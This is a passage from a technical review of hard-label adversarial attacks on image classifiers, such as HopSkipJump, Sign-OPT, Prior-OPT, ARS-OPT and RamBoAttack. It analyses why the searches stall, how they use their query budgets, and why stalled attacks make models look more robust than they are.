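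Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump's gradient estimates with the true gradients on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the comparison on hard cases while also recording φ would directly test Vo and colleagues' explanation.

If the boundary around a CIFAR-10 image were flat, 50,000 efficiently used probes would bring HopSkipJump within about 5% of the minimum distortion and Sign-OPT within about 0.1%. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain a CIFAR-10 run that stays at several times the minimum between 50,000 and 100,000 queries. A local minimum or a plateau is more likely.

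One small observation favours local minima over plateaus. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times from different starting points, and the runs ended at just two solutions. On a plateau, they would probably have ended in ten different places. But this test used a single image and an untargeted attack, so it may not represent the hard cases.

On ImageNet, slow convergence is a much more plausible explanation for the stall. By the same calculation, both attacks would still be at more than twice the minimum distortion after 50,000 probes, and another 50,000 would reduce the distortion by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

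This makes Vo and colleagues' ImageNet example harder to interpret. They attacked a picture of a white stork, with goldfish as the target class. After 100,000 queries the three older attacks had distortions between 11.8 and 13.6, while RamBoAttack had reached about 6.2, so a much closer image existed. A pair counted as a hard case on ImageNet if its distortion was at least 15 after 50,000 queries. But if this pair met that criterion, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump were both still improving, by at least 9% over the next 50,000 queries. They may have been slow, heading for a poor local minimum, or both.

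### The gap to white-box attacks

Comparison with a white-box attack, usually Carlini and Wagner's C&W, also indicates how much closer to the source image a search could have come. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues reached an average distortion of 3.11 with OPT after about 237,000 queries, compared with 1.94 for C&W. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.145 against 0.101) and almost absent on MNIST (1.01 against 0.99).

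They attribute the ImageNet gap to the limited number of queries, and their figures support this. OPT's distortion fell by 34% between about 127,000 and 237,000 queries. If the boundary were flat and the search still far from the minimum, the distortion would have fallen by about 27%, so OPT showed no sign of stalling. Sign-OPT later reached an average distortion of 1.21 on the same type of network, though not necessarily on the same images.

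OPT's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 look more like a stall. Their average distortion fell only from 0.237 to 0.230 between about 141,000 and 187,000 queries, while C&W reached 0.190. If C&W had found the minimum, OPT removed 15% of its remaining excess distortion over those queries. On a flat boundary it would have removed about two thirds. The comparison is rough because these are averages over runs of different lengths, but it agrees with Vo and colleagues' finding that some targeted CIFAR-10 searches stop early.

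HopSkipJump shows a similar contrast between datasets. Chen and colleagues found that its targeted version matched C&W, a white-box attack, on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, so a typical run there gets close to the source image and the hard cases are exceptions. On ImageNet, its median distortion after 20,000 queries was 10.95, compared with 0.96 for C&W, so even a typical targeted run still has much distortion left to remove.

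Brendel and colleagues concluded that the Boundary Attack was competitive with C&W. Cheng and colleagues attribute this conclusion to a comparison that ran C&W with a single setting for the trade-off between distortion and misclassification, without searching for the best one. On three ImageNet networks, the untargeted Boundary Attack ended with a median distortion 12% to 24% higher than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. That gap is small for a method that doesn't use gradients, and it suggests that running an untargeted attack for long enough overcomes most of the difficulty.

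### Other evidence on local minima and starting images

Chen and colleagues had already raised the possibility of bad local minima in targeted attacks, but did not test it. Their convergence theorem does not rule this out, because even with exact gradients it guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, which may be far from the closest boundary point.

More recent work often treats local minima as a practical problem. The attack in *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect and escape them. Duwe (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, argues that label-only feedback produces "rugged loss landscapes". A rugged landscape has many local minima, which makes it nearly the opposite of a plateau.

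Other papers focus on where the search starts. *CGBA* (2023) reports that a better initial boundary point improves targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues observe that random starting directions often lead to a distant part of the boundary and are hard to refine with fewer than 100 queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that gradient estimates typically help only once the image is in a narrow part of the target region, where moving towards the source is likely to lose the target label. This conflicts with Vo and colleagues' view that gradient estimation works well at the beginning of a search.

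Yuan and colleagues measured how the number of starting images affects targeted attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Within 5,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images with one starting image of the target class, 57.9% with three, and 77.4% with thirty.

These results confirm that the starting image matters, but most of the failures were not stalls. With one image of the target class, the attack found a direction that reached that class in only 42.0% of runs, even when allowed 10,000 queries. Most of the failed runs therefore had no direction to refine. More starting images helped mainly by giving the attack more chances to find such a direction.

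Recent work also supports slow convergence as an explanation for the stalling. Xu and colleagues designed ARS-OPT-S to converge faster, not to escape local minima. After 20,000 queries in targeted ImageNet attacks, its mean distortion was less than half of HopSkipJump's. Local minima can't have been the main reason HopSkipJump's distortion stayed high in most of those runs, unless ARS-OPT-S also happened to avoid them.

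### Why a stalled attack makes a model look robust

A model's robustness on a given image depends on the distance to the closest misclassified image. An attack reports the closest one it finds, which may be farther away than the true closest but can't be nearer. If the search stalls too early, the attack overestimates the model's robustness by the difference between the two distances.

Stalled searches can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose every image has a true minimum distortion of 0.5 on model A and 0.3 on model B. The attack always finds the minimum on A, but on B it stalls at 1.0 for 30% of the images. The average distortion is then 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B, so B looks slightly more robust even though every image is easier to attack on B. The median would still rank the models correctly, but it would not show the stalls. Vo and colleagues therefore report means as well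 as medians.

Success rates have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy under attack as its original accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate, so every missed adversarial example counts as a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network defended with adversarial training, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.03. HopSkipJump succeeded on 0.9% of images after 500 queries and 1.2% after 5,000. Yuan and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 5.7% with the same 5,000 queries, so the small gain from HopSkipJump's extra queries didn't show that few adversarial examples remained.

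Brendel and colleagues had warned that weak attacks led to premature claims of robustness. Using a white-box attack reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because white-box attacks can also miss the closest adversarial image. For example, Vo and colleagues found that the hard-label RamBoAttack outperformed the white-box C&W attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network when given at least 10,000 queries.

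Someone evaluating their own model can run several attacks from several starting images and keep the smallest distortion for each source image. If each starting image had an independent 30% chance of leading to a stall, five starting images would all fail only 0.24% of the time. For a difficult pair of classes, the failures are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. An outside attacker needs more queries for every additional run, and Vo and colleagues point out that trying many starting images also makes detection more likely.

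## Keeping gradient estimates useful near the optimum

Late in a search, a gradient estimate can fail because of sampling noise, poor scaling or missing signal. Sampling noise arises because a few hundred probes cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Scaling is poor when the probes, binary searches or steps are the wrong length for the remaining distortion, or when the ray distance g curves far more in some directions than in others. Signal is missing when the labels don't depend on the probe's direction. Most published refinements reduce sampling noise or improve scaling.

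### HopSkipJump's schedules

HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t. A budget of 25,000 queries therefore lasts about 50 rounds, and the last round uses about 700 probes. The probe radius is the current distortion divided by d, and the first step size it tries is the current distortion divided by √t.

Numerical differentiation normally uses a step close to the size of the rounding error, but Chen and colleagues point out that binary search leaves the image slightly off the boundary. Their radius rule therefore uses a longer probe, which typically moves as far along the boundary normal as the largest offset the search allows. The probe and the offset shrink together as the attack approaches the source image.

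The step rule adapts less well. On a flat boundary, the best step close to the minimum is about 2γ times the excess distance, where γ is the alignment of the gradient estimate with the boundary normal. HopSkipJump's first step can be far longer, as in the earlier example from round 25. The aligned part of each step moves the search towards the minimum, while the random sideways part moves it away. For a 32 × 32 colour image, these effects balance at a distance about 14% above the minimum in round 25 and 8% above it in round 50.

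Larger batches lower this floor by raising γ. If every round had 100 probes, the probes used in those 50 rounds would be enough for about 240 rounds, and the balance would be at 12% instead of 8%.

Chen and colleagues tested the step rule on CIFAR-10 against steps that shrank in proportion to 1/t, steps that stayed a fixed multiple of the distance, constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a grid search that tried many lengths and kept the best. Their rule gave the lowest median distortion, and constant steps did badly. The grid search used up queries at the start but eventually converged at a similar rate. Since a grid search avoids overlong steps, the flat-boundary floor probably overstates the problem on real networks.

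Sign-OPT chooses its step size by line search, which adapts to the angle φ as well as to the distance. The best tilt on a flat boundary is γ tan φ. For a 32 × 32 image and 200 probes, this is 1.7° when the distortion is 1% above the minimum and 0.17° when it is 0.01% above. A line search can follow this change if it tries short enough steps and measures the ray distance precisely enough, but it can't improve the step's direction.

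### Dividing the budget between rounds

HopSkipJump's square-root growth is a rule of thumb, but Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) derived a query allocation for *GeoDA*, an untargeted attack that treats the boundary as locally flat. In each round, GeoDA estimates the normal at the current boundary point, then moves from the source image in that direction until it reaches the boundary again.

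The derivation assumes that the error from N probes is proportional to 1/√N and that each later round multiplies an earlier error by a factor λ below 1. After T rounds, the total error is then proportional to

Σ λ^(T−t) / √N_t,

where N_t is the number of queries in round t and the N_t add up to the budget. At the best allocation, moving one query from any round to another must bring no gain, so λ^(T−t) · N_t^(−3/2) has to be the same in every round. This gives

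N_(t+1) / N_t = λ^(−2/3).

If each round halves the error left by earlier rounds, early precision is wasted because later rounds would remove most of the error anyway. The number of queries should therefore grow by 59% per round. With 10,000 queries over ten rounds, the first round uses 58 and the last uses 3,737. The total error is 31% lower than with 1,000 queries per round.

The 1/√N assumption holds only when there are more probes than dimensions. With 200 probes in 150,528 dimensions, the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the normal, and doubling the number of probes hardly changes the angle. GeoDA therefore samples only low-frequency patterns, which span far fewer dimensions.

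The allocation did not keep GeoDA ahead late in the search. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues report a mean distortion of 20.1 for GeoDA and 44.5 for HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, the figures were 9.7 and 11.6, and Sign-OPT had reached 8.8. On a Swin Transformer, GeoDA led HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but finished at 19.1, compared with 10.6 for HopSkipJump. These results don't isolate the effect of the allocation, because the flat approximation and the restricted sampling could also have held GeoDA back.

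PopSkipJump, the version of HopSkipJump for classifiers with random answers, uses enough probes in each round to match the alignment that HopSkipJump would expect in the same round without noise. To calculate how many are needed, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues model the probability of each label as a smooth curve across the boundary and estimate the curve's position and steepness during the binary search.

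If noise reverses a fraction ν of the labels, the required number of probes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ν)². A round that needs 500 probes without noise would need 2,000 if noise reversed a quarter of the labels, and 50,000 if it reversed 45%. Increasing the probe radius also helps because it moves the probes to places where the labels are less random, so PopSkipJump adjusts the radius as well.

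### Sampling in fewer dimensions

Alignment depends on the ratio of probes to dimensions, so an attack can also improve alignment by searching fewer dimensions. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adapts HopSkipJump to do this by drawing probes from a lower-dimensional space, built from enlarged low-resolution noise, low-frequency patterns, or the main directions in which gradients vary on other models.

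Suppose the subspace has m dimensions and contains a fraction ρ² of the gradient's squared length. With q probes, the average squared alignment is then about ρ² · 2q/(πm), compared with 2q/(πd) in the full d-dimensional space. Restricting probes to the subspace therefore helps when ρ² is greater than m/d and hurts when it is smaller. For example, 56 × 56 colour noise has one sixteenth of the dimensions of a 224 × 224 image. If it contains half of the gradient's squared length, each probe adds as much to the average squared alignment as eight probes in the full space.

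Restricting the search to a subspace also limits how close it can get to the optimum. On a flat boundary, if the subspace contains half of the normal's squared length, the smallest perturbation the search can find is about 41% larger than the true minimum. If it contains 90%, the gap is about 5%. An attack could avoid this limit by widening the subspace late in the search.

Tests on ImageNet have not shown such a limit within the usual query budgets. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues found that QEBA's mean distortion was 26% below HopSkipJump's after 2,000 queries and 53% below it after 20,000. QEBA reduces sampling noise but doesn't restore missing signal, and it can remove signal that lies outside the subspace.

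### Gradients from surrogate models

An attacker who owns a similar classifier can differentiate it and use the result as a guess at the target model's gradient. Ma and colleagues call this guess a prior and the attacker's model a surrogate. In each round, their attack finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary, then computes the gradient of the surrogate's g at that point. This takes no queries to the target model.

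Targeted attacks need an extra step, because a ray that reaches the target class in one model may miss it in the other. The attack checks which class the surrogate assigns one unit beyond the target model's boundary and uses that class if it is wrong. Otherwise, it uses the first wrong class the surrogate gives within a distance of 200. The prior may therefore be for a class other than the one the attacker wants.

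The attack makes the priors and random probes perpendicular to one another and combines them in one of two ways. Prior-Sign-OPT uses one query on each direction and adds them all with equal weight. Prior-OPT first adds up the random probes by sign into a single vector. It then uses binary searches to measure the slope of g along that vector and along each prior, and weights each direction by its slope.

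Let αᵢ be the alignment of prior i with the true gradient, and let A be the sum of αᵢ² over s priors. With q directions in total, Prior-OPT has

E[γ²] = A + (1 − A) · [2(q − s − 1)/π + 1] / (d − s).

For a 224 × 224 colour image, with 200 directions and one prior with an alignment of 0.1, Sign-OPT has an alignment of about 0.029, Prior-Sign-OPT 0.036 and Prior-OPT 0.104. Progress on a flat boundary is proportional to the squared alignment, γ², so a Prior-OPT step removes about 13 times as much of the excess as a Sign-OPT step.

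Prior-Sign-OPT gives a prior the same weight as each random vector, so it makes poor use of an accurate one. Even if the prior were the exact gradient, combining it with 199 random vectors would give an estimate whose alignment with the gradient is only 0.07. For a 32 × 32 image and 200 directions, Ma and colleagues calculate that one prior improves on Sign-OPT only if the prior's alignment is between about 0.014 and 0.611.

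In untargeted attacks on a 101-layer residual network, Prior-OPT with a 50-layer surrogate of the same family reached a mean distortion of 7.1 after 2,000 queries, compared with 21.2 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT reached 2.2 and Sign-OPT 4.8. With the same surrogate, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT against a vision transformer, with a final distortion of 5.2 compared with 4.6. But surrogates trained differently from the target can still help. Against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, five ordinary ImageNet surrogates reduced the final distortion from 35.7 to 5.7.

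Priors reduce sampling noise by adding information from outside the queries. Ma and colleagues also tested priors without any random probes, in targeted attacks on the GC ViT transformer. With two equally weighted surrogates, the mean distortion fell to 37.8 within 5,000 queries and stayed there until 20,000. Sign-OPT, which used only random probes, reached 13.2. A search limited to surrogate gradients stops making progress when those gradients no longer point downhill on the target model, even if a usable slope remains in other directions.

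### Small batches early, large batches late

Ma and colleagues varied the number of directions per step for Prior-OPT in untargeted attacks on a Swin Transformer. Using fewer directions gave lower distortions early in the search, while using more gave lower distortions late in the search.

The alignment formula suggests why. A prior contributes α² to each step regardless of the number of random probes, and each random probe adds about 2/(πd). Suppose each step also needs h queries for binary and line searches. Progress per query is then

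(α² + 2q/(πd)) / (q + h),

which rises with q only if α² is less than 2h/(πd). With h = 100 and a 224 × 224 colour image, the threshold is an alignment of 0.021. A better prior favours short rounds, because the attack can consult the surrogate more often. A worse prior favours long rounds, because they spread the cost of the searches over more probes.

This would explain the result if the surrogate's alignment falls during the search, which is plausible because the attack first removes the distortion that the surrogate's gradient can help remove. The paper doesn't report α during the attacks, so the explanation is untested. The ablation also covers only an attack with priors, so it doesn't show that all gradient estimates need larger batches near the optimum.

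### Why measured slopes fall behind in targeted attacks

Ma and colleagues report that in targeted attacks, Prior-OPT leads below 5,000 queries and Prior-Sign-OPT leads afterwards, although Prior-OPT's more accurate weights should help throughout a search. In the detailed results, the query count at which the lead changes varies widely between networks. The table gives mean distortions with two surrogates. The Swin Transformer figures come from Xu and colleagues.

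| Network | Prior-Sign-OPT takes the lead | Prior-Sign-OPT at 20,000 | Prior-OPT at 20,000 | Sign-OPT at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 1,000–2,000 queries | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 4,000–5,000 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| GC ViT | 10,000–12,000 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Swin Transformer | 15,000–20,000 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches make Prior-OPT use many queries when the priors are poor. These queries can explain only part of the gap between Prior-OPT and Sign-OPT. Over the last 5,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT reduced its distortion by 6%, from 19.2 to 18.0, while Sign-OPT started from a similar distortion of 20.4 and reduced it by 20%. If the priors had become useless and the number of queries per step were the only difference, Prior-OPT would have to use about 3.5 times as many queries per step as Sign-OPT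 to progress this slowly. But three extra binary searches of 20 queries each would add only about 30% to a batch of 200.

Measurement error is another possible cause. Like OPT, Prior-OPT divides the difference between two ray distances by a small probe size σ, which magnifies any error in those distances. As the gradient shrinks, so does the true difference, but the search tolerance stays at 0.0001.

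But the same tolerance has a larger effect on the random probes, which both variants use. The vector that combines 198 probes has a slope about 11 times as large as a typical single probe's. An error large enough to spoil its measured slope would therefore also spoil most of the individual signs and harm Prior-Sign-OPT's performance too. The paper's settings don't include σ, but this comparison holds for any value used in both measurements.

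For example, with σ = 0.001, a distortion of 15 and an angle φ of 45° on a 224 × 224 image, a typical single probe changes the ray distance by 0.00004, which is less than the tolerance, while the combined vector changes it by 0.00043. Even if the errors gave two useless priors the largest possible weights, Prior-OPT's alignment would fall by only about 8%.

PARS-OPT, a later attack described below, provides stronger evidence against both explanations. It also measures slopes along surrogate gradients with binary searches, and it uses extra queries to judge the surrogates. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer with the same two surrogates, it reached 6.9 after 20,000 queries, compared with Prior-OPT's 18.3, so measuring slopes does not in itself make an attack stall.

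The attacks move differently. Prior-OPT searches for the best immediate step along a direction weighted mostly towards a promising prior. In a targeted attack, that prior may lead towards the wrong class or a poor local minimum. This could explain its fast start and early slowdown, but no experiment has tested this directly. One test would be to run Prior-Sign-OPT from the images where Prior-OPT stalled. If progress recovered, the cause would be Prior-OPT's estimator rather than the position it had reached, which would be the cause if progress stayed slow.

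### Carrying past gradients forward

ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, keeps Sign-OPT's probes but changes the update. Alongside the current direction θ, it stores a second vector m that accumulates past gradient estimates. Both start at the same direction. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack forms a lookahead direction θ̃ = (1 − a)θ + a·m, where a is between 0 and 1.
2. At θ̃, it combines the signs of its probes into a unit vector v and measures the slope D of the ray distance along v.
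3. It sets the new θ to θ̃ − Dv/L̂ and the new m to m − (ζ/a) · Dv/E[γ²].

L̂ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of g changes, and ζ = E[γ²]²/L̂ controls the size of the momentum update. The convergence analysis determines a.

On average, Dv points along the true gradient but has only E[γ²] times its length, and dividing by E[γ²] corrects for this. For 200 probes and a 224 × 224 colour image, the correction scales Dv up by a factor of about 1,180. A single corrected estimate is still almost all noise, but as m accumulates estimates over many rounds, the noise partly cancels and the direction they share builds up.

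Momentum mainly addresses poor scaling. If g curves ten times as strongly in one direction as in another, ordinary gradient descent must take steps short enough for the strongly curved direction, so it moves slowly along the other. In the standard theory with exact gradients, the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio of the curvatures, but with momentum it grows only with the square root, so a tenfold difference slows the search by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. The attacker must still choose L̂ well. Near the minimum of a flat boundary, the right value is the minimum distortion, which the attacker doesn't know in advance.

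Xu and colleagues prove a 1/T² rate for an idealised version, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the ray distance is convex, which it generally isn't, that the corrected gradient estimate is right on average, and that ζ is small enough.

Even if the assumptions held, the bound would guarantee little for an attack with 20,000 queries. The rate depends on T multiplied by E[γ²], which is only 0.085 for 100 rounds of 200 probes on a 224 × 224 image. With the best choice of the theorem's free constant, the guaranteed reduction in the excess is at most 0.2%, and measured performance is much better.

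The table shows mean distortions from Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The suffix S marks methods that draw their random probes from a 56 × 56 colour subspace. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to ARS-OPT. The PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT results here each use two surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
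|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

The new update helped most in targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, where ARS-OPT's distortion was 65% lower than Sign-OPT's. On Inception-v4, it was 22% lower in targeted attacks but 6% higher in untargeted ones. ARS-OPT-S, which restricts the probes to a subspace, had 42% to 58% lower distortion than ARS-OPT in all four comparisons, so much of its advantage comes from sampling fewer dimensions.

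Surrogates helped untargeted attacks but added almost nothing to ARS-OPT by the end of targeted ones. Combined with subspace sampling, they worsened the final targeted results on both networks. Xu and colleagues attribute ARS-OPT-S's targeted results to the lookahead direction, which they say stabilises the search and reduces the risk of reaching a local minimum. They don't measure how often either attack reaches one, and faster convergence could produce the same distortions.

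### What remains on an exact plateau

If g is constant over a region, more probes only average more noise. Searching a smaller subspace finds no slope either, and a line search within the region finds no shorter ray. Momentum can still move the search a little. When the measured slope is zero, ARS-OPT leaves m unchanged and moves θ part of the way towards it. The search can leave the plateau if m lies beyond its edge, but otherwise it settles at m.

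A surrogate can still provide a useful direction, because its boundary may slope where the target model's is flat. Prior-OPT would discard this direction, because it measures the slope on the target model over a short distance, gets zero and gives the prior no weight. Prior-Sign-OPT could even move the wrong way. Its probes all succeed on a plateau, as Sign-OPT's do, so it would turn towards the surrogate's uphill direction as if that led to a shorter ray.

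To use the surrogate, an attack would have to take a long step in the surrogate's downhill direction before measuring the ray distance on the target model. Each attempt would take one query to check whether the new ray is shorter, and a binary search if it is. The surrogate's direction is only a guess, but on an exact plateau the target model's nearby labels give no indication of where to look.

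## Refinement with block changes and other random searches

An attack can also improve an image without estimating a gradient. It proposes a change, calculates the distortion by comparing the changed image with the source, and queries the model only to check the label. RamBoAttack combines this kind of search with gradient estimation, and several other attacks rely on it entirely.

### RamBoAttack's three stages

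RamBoAttack runs a random search called BlockDescent between two stages of gradient estimation. Vo and colleagues tested one version that uses HopSkipJump for the first stage and Sign-OPT for the last, and another that uses Sign-OPT for both. They preferred Sign-OPT for the last stage because they found it better at refining images, which fits the earlier calculation that HopSkipJump loses efficiency close to the minimum.

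The first stage ends when about T queries have reduced the distortion by less than a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.01, and T is 500 for HopSkipJump and 400 for Sign-OPT. Because the threshold is a fixed amount, a run at a lower distortion needs a larger percentage improvement to continue. With HopSkipJump, a run at a distortion of 5 has to improve by 0.2% over 500 queries, while a run at 0.3 has to improve by 3.3%.

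BlockDescent then repeats these steps:

1. The attack sets a step size δ from the pixel differences between the current image and the source image. It uses the largest difference on CIFAR-10 and the median on ImageNet.
2. It picks random positions, one on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, and takes a 3 × 3 block around each, in a single colour channel.
3. It moves every value in these blocks by δ towards the corresponding source value.
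4. If the distortion has not fallen, it discards the change without a query.
5. Otherwise it queries the new image, and keeps the change only if the label is still the required one.
6. Once every position has had a turn, it divides δ by a factor λ (1.2 on CIFAR-10, 2 on ImageNet) and begins a new cycle.

Progress varies from one query to the next, so the attack compares the mean distortion over the last T queries with the mean over the T queries before them. It leaves BlockDescent when the difference is too small.

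### Why a block move needs no gradient

Suppose a block has k values that differ from the source by a₁, …, a_k, ignoring signs. Moving each by δ changes the squared distortion by

kδ² − 2δ(a₁ + … + a_k),

so the distortion falls only if the average difference in the block is greater than δ/2.

For example, take a block in which four values differ from the source by 0.3 and five by 0.1, an average difference of 0.19. A move of δ = 0.4 would increase the distortion, so the attack makes no query. If the next cycle halves δ to 0.2, every difference in the block has size 0.1 after the move, and the squared distortion falls by 0.32. A total distortion of 1 would fall to 0.82. The attack then needs one query to check whether the image still has the required label.

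The attacker knows in advance that moving towards the source reduces the distortion unless the move overshoots, so it only has to learn whether the image stays adversarial. The image also doesn't have to lie on the decision boundary, so BlockDescent needs no binary search.

Block moves are much larger than gradient probes. If a distortion of 1 is spread over a 32 × 32 colour image like Gaussian noise, a typical block passes the distortion test when δ is below about 0.029. Moving nine values by that amount changes the image by 0.086, more than 200 times the length of a HopSkipJump probe at the same distortion. Each value shifts by about 7 levels out of 255, so rounding does not erase the move.

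Far from the minimum of a flat boundary, the signs of the perturbation are mostly unrelated to the boundary normal. About half of the possible block moves therefore keep the label, and each one that pushes the image further into the target region allows other moves to bring it back toward the boundary without changing the label.

### Escaping one valley and stalling in another place

In the earlier two-dimensional example, RamBoAttack always ended at or near the closest point. The calculation below, in which each block is a single coordinate, shows how it can escape the worse valley when the source is at (1, −4).

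The gradient stage can stop at the local minimum near (0.14, −2.04), which is 2.14 from the source. The larger coordinate difference from the source is 1.96, so δ starts at that value. Moving the first coordinate by 1.96 would increase the distortion, and moving the second by the same amount would lose the label. In the next cycle δ is 1.63, and moving the first coordinate takes the search past the peak to (1.77, −2.04), in the other valley. The attack keeps this move because the label is still right and the distortion has fallen slightly, to 2.11. Four cycles later δ is 0.79, and the second coordinate can move down by that amount. The distortion drops to 1.41, close to the global minimum of 1.30.

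The escape in this example depends on a step long enough to clear the peak. On an image, one block move covers much less of the distance to the source, so the example probably overstates how easily BlockDescent can jump between separate regions. BlockDescent also cannot make progress on an exact plateau that surrounds the source, because every image with lower distortion then has the source label.

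BlockDescent can even stall where gradient estimation would work well. Suppose the source is at (0, 0) and the target region is everything with 0.6x + 0.8y ≥ 1. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1. From (1, 0.5), which is 12% farther away, reducing either coordinate moves the point out of the target region, whatever the value of δ. Getting closer requires reducing x and increasing y together, which BlockDescent doesn't do. The gradient of the ray distance g is 0.56 at that point, so a gradient-estimating attack has a clear slope to follow, which is a good reason for the third stage.

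### Results on hard cases and on ordinary pairs

The broadest test covered all 90,000 CIFAR-10 pairs of source and starting images. After 50,000 queries, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT at distortion thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, about a fifth as many at 0.8, and about half as many at 0.7. The attack therefore improves the worst runs more reliably than it does moderately poor ones.

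The class-balanced samples show a similar pattern. The table gives distortions after 50,000 queries, with the first-stage attack in brackets for RamBoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 standard deviation | CIFAR-10 median | ImageNet mean | ImageNet standard deviation | ImageNet median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.319 | 23.73 | 15.65 | 20.71 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.460 | 0.683 | 0.273 | 7.09 | 5.11 | 4.87 |
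| Sign-OPT | 0.420 | 0.562 | 0.267 | 7.79 | 7.84 | 5.87 |
| RamBoAttack (HopSkipJump) | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.260 | 4.80 | 3.70 | 3.92 |
| RamBoAttack (Sign-OPT) | 0.306 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 5.02 | 4.57 | 3.84 |

On CIFAR-10, starting with HopSkipJump and then switching methods lowered the mean by 35% compared with HopSkipJump alone, but the median by only 5%. Nearly all the benefit came from runs that would have ended badly. On ImageNet, the median fell by 20%, so switching also helped typical runs, many of which were probably still converging slowly.

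Vo and colleagues also tested RamBoAttack on two sets of 400 CIFAR-10 pairs and one set of 120 ImageNet pairs on which competing attacks had failed. RamBoAttack reached lower distortions than those attacks, with less variation between pairs.

This way of choosing pairs exaggerates the difference. Suppose two equally good attacks each stall on a random 5% of pairs. On pairs selected because the first attack stalled, the first fails on 100% and the second still fails on only 5%, so the second looks far better.

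Vo and colleagues also built a set of 115 CIFAR-10 pairs from RamBoAttack's own failures and ran all the attacks on it. RamBoAttack still had the lowest mean and median distortions, and the gaps in success rate were largest at 25,000 queries. This is better evidence than the results on the rivals' hard sets, because the selection worked against RamBoAttack rather than for it. Together with the full count of 90,000 pairs, it makes a real improvement on hard cases likely.

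RamBoAttack also depended less on the starting image. With ten alternative starting images for each source, its distortions were lower and less variable than those of the other attacks on both the hard pairs and a balanced sample. All the attacks performed similarly on pairs that had not been hard.

### Which part of the attack helps

Vo and colleagues did not run RamBoAttack with one of its stages removed, but the timing of its progress gives some indirect evidence that switching to BlockDescent helped. On the CIFAR-10 hard sets, its success rate was similar to HopSkipJump's and Sign-OPT's at very low query budgets and became higher than theirs at around 10,000 queries, roughly when the attack switched to BlockDescent. However, a restart, a longer step or a different random search at that point might also have helped.

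Only λ was varied, on 100 ImageNet pairs. Performance changed little between λ = 1 and λ = 5 and was best at 2, even though δ never shrinks when λ = 1. This may be because cycles are long. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 positions, and at 16 per move a full cycle takes 9,408 candidate moves. A run may therefore complete only a few cycles and make much of its gain before δ has changed much.

The RamBoAttack paper also argues that square blocks suit networks with convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of an image. In two examples, the attack's changes were concentrated in the regions that mattered most to the network for recognizing the target class. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead would test whether the square shape matters.

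On defended CIFAR-10 models, RamBoAttack's clearest gain was against a region-based classifier, where it reached much lower distortions than the other hard-label attacks. The classifier's majority voting disrupts binary search, which RamBoAttack's block moves don't need. Chen and colleagues had loosened HopSkipJump's binary search, but Vo and colleagues do not mention doing so, so part of the gap may come from HopSkipJump's settings.

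RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump against adversarial training and defensive distillation. Vo and colleagues report that adversarial training still cut RamBoAttack's success rate from about 99% to 43% at a distortion of 1.0 with 25,000 queries.

### Evolution strategies that adapt their sampling

BlockDescent chooses positions uniformly, so it never learns which parts of the image are worth changing. Evolution strategies can learn this from earlier candidates. They draw random changes from a Gaussian distribution and gradually adjust its spread in each dimension.

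Evolutionary Attack (2019) is the (1+1) strategy that came fairly close to Sign-OPT on most networks in Ma and colleagues' tests. According to Duwe, it starts from a large random perturbation, then samples a small grid of changes and enlarges the grid to full size by interpolation.

Duwe's own attack, DACES (2026), samples 23 candidates per generation. It ranks them by distortion, with a large penalty for any that keep the source label, and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones. The top candidate gets about a quarter of the weight. A full covariance matrix for 150,528 dimensions would have more than 22 billion entries, so DACES tracks only the variance of each dimension.

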